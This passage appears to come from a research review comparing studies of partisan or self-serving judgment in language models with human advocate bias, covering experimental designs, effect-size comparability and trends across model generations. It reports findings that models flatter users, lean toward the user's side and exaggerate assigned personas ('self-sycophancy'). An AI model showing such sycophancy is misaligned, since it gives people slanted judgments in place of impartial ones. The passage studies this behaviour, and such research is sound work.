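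Models given a partisan persona may give the answer they associate with it and largely ignore new information. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave partisan personas to GPT-5.1 and Gemini and had them read briefing material. GPT-5.1 exaggerated its persona's hostility to the other party, while Gemini exaggerated its persona's loyalty to its own party. The paper calls this "self-sycophancy" because the model defers to its own stereotype of the persona.

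If "You represent Jones" worked in the same way, the model would give the figure it expects from a plaintiff's lawyer, whatever the file contained. The gap between sides would then be about the same size whether the role came before or after the file, and it would hardly change as the evidence against Jones got stronger. Either result would be evidence against biased reading in models. The effect could be weaker for a bare assignment to one side of a traffic case, though, because a political persona is a much richer stereotype.

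### What each design can support

No study in the table combines a neutral baseline, a role swap, a timing comparison and several prompt wordings.

| Study | Neutral baseline | Role swap | Timing varied | Several wordings | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Yes, summaries with no role | Yes, opposite clients in civil cases | No | No | Advocates' summaries omit more facts; weak evidence that the omissions favour the client |
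| Christian and Mazor | Yes, a blinded copy | Yes, of the user's side | No | Both orders, and several requests for impartiality | A label for the user's side shifts verdicts in two models |
| Klem and Peters | No | Yes, of the narrator | No | No | Models often clear both narrators, at rates that depend on the access route |
| *What Did They Mean?* | Partly, third-person versions | No | No | First and third person | A possible lean towards the narrator, within the range of chance |
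| Okada and colleagues | No | No | No | No | One model claims slightly more credit than blame |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Yes, the model as an outsider | Yes, among recipients | No | No | A stake changes divisions, in no consistent direction |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, the default trial | Partly, each party strengthened in turn | No | No | Instructions to judges and parties change how closely judgments match real ones |
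| Wu and colleagues | Partly, the unsure defendants | Guilt and innocence, not sides | No | Personas and worked examples | GPT-4's response to an offer depended on stated guilt and on the prompt |

Christian and Mazor's design meets the most requirements for a side-gap experiment. Changing "my side" to "the side you represent" would bring it closer to the litigation experiment, and asking for a sum instead of a verdict would put the two experiments' results in the same units. Their prompts already contain the whole dispute, so the side label could also go before or after the two accounts.

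### Comparing models with people

Only the credit-and-blame study allows a fair comparison between the size of the bias in people and in agents, because both did the same task and the same code analysed their answers. The Llama-3.3-70B agents' bias was 38 percent of the human bias in rating points, but nearly as large in standard deviations (0.43 against 0.48), because the agents' answers varied less from one another. The difference in rating points measures how much credit shifts, while the difference in standard deviations measures how consistently individuals favour themselves.

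The human and model litigation figures can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The human fairness gap in 1993 was 0.53 standard deviations, measured against how much individuals on the same side disagreed. Christian and Mazor report 1.18 for GPT-4.1 and 3.42 for Qwen2.5-7B, but they divide the average swing by how much the swing varied from one dispute to the next. Their figures therefore don't show that the models are two to six times as biased as the students. A model that moved by a negligible 0.1 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across disputes, would score 10 on their scale.

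The direction is easier to compare, and the evidence on it is mixed. Models lean towards the user as human advocates lean towards their client, and Llama's agents, like people, claimed more credit than blame. But GPT-4's unsure defendants moved in the opposite direction from unsure human defendants, and in Hosseini and Khanna's problems, having a stake changed the models' divisions but not people's. These results don't support a general claim that models are more or less partisan than people, partly because a user's side, a persona and a client are such different things to favour.

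### Newer and more capable models

Comparing GPT-4.1 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B doesn't establish whether stronger models are better at keeping their role apart from their judgment. GPT-4.1's shift towards the user was 42 percent smaller than that of Qwen, which was biased towards the user in all 60 disputes. But GPT-4.1 shifted more than Qwen when Christian and Mazor tested decisions about loans, promotions and the like. Mentioning a person's race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 logits on average and Qwen's by 1.34. The models also come from different companies and were trained differently, so capability may not explain the differences between them.

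In the plea-bargaining simulation, the more capable model responded more to its role. With personas, GPT-3.5 accepted the offer about 60 percent of the time whether the defendant was guilty, innocent or unsure, while GPT-4's acceptance rate fell by about 80 percentage points when the defendant was innocent. Guilt or innocence should affect a defendant's decision, so GPT-4's larger shift isn't evidence of greater bias. But a weak model can look impartial because it ignores its role. If the gap between sides grew from one model generation to the next, an experimenter would first need to check that the older model was responding to its assigned side.

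Some evidence suggests improvement. Klem and Peters describe an earlier audit by Kirgis and colleagues, who scored how strongly OpenAI's models flattered users in 20-turn conversations. The average fell from 1.98 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for GPT-5 through the API, and from 1.66 to 0.78 in ChatGPT. These drops are large, but the scores measure overt praise and similar behaviour, and a model that stops flattering users can still take their side in a dispute.

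Different measures of sycophancy can also rank the same models differently. Klem and Peters cite two benchmarks, one that tests whether a model agrees with a user's factual claims and another that tests whether it protects a user's self-image. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on the first and the least on the second. A trend on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence about side gaps in settlement cases.

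Of the studies that reversed sides, Klem and Peters's tested the newest models, but developers have since released stronger ones. Klem and Peters ran most of the models they tested with little or no extended reasoning, and a model that reasons at length might judge more evenly or find better arguments for its side. The largest difference they found was between DeepSeek's API and its app, whose rates of clearing both narrators differed by 39 points. A study that tested an old model through one and a new model through the other could therefore find a large trend, in either direction, where none exists.
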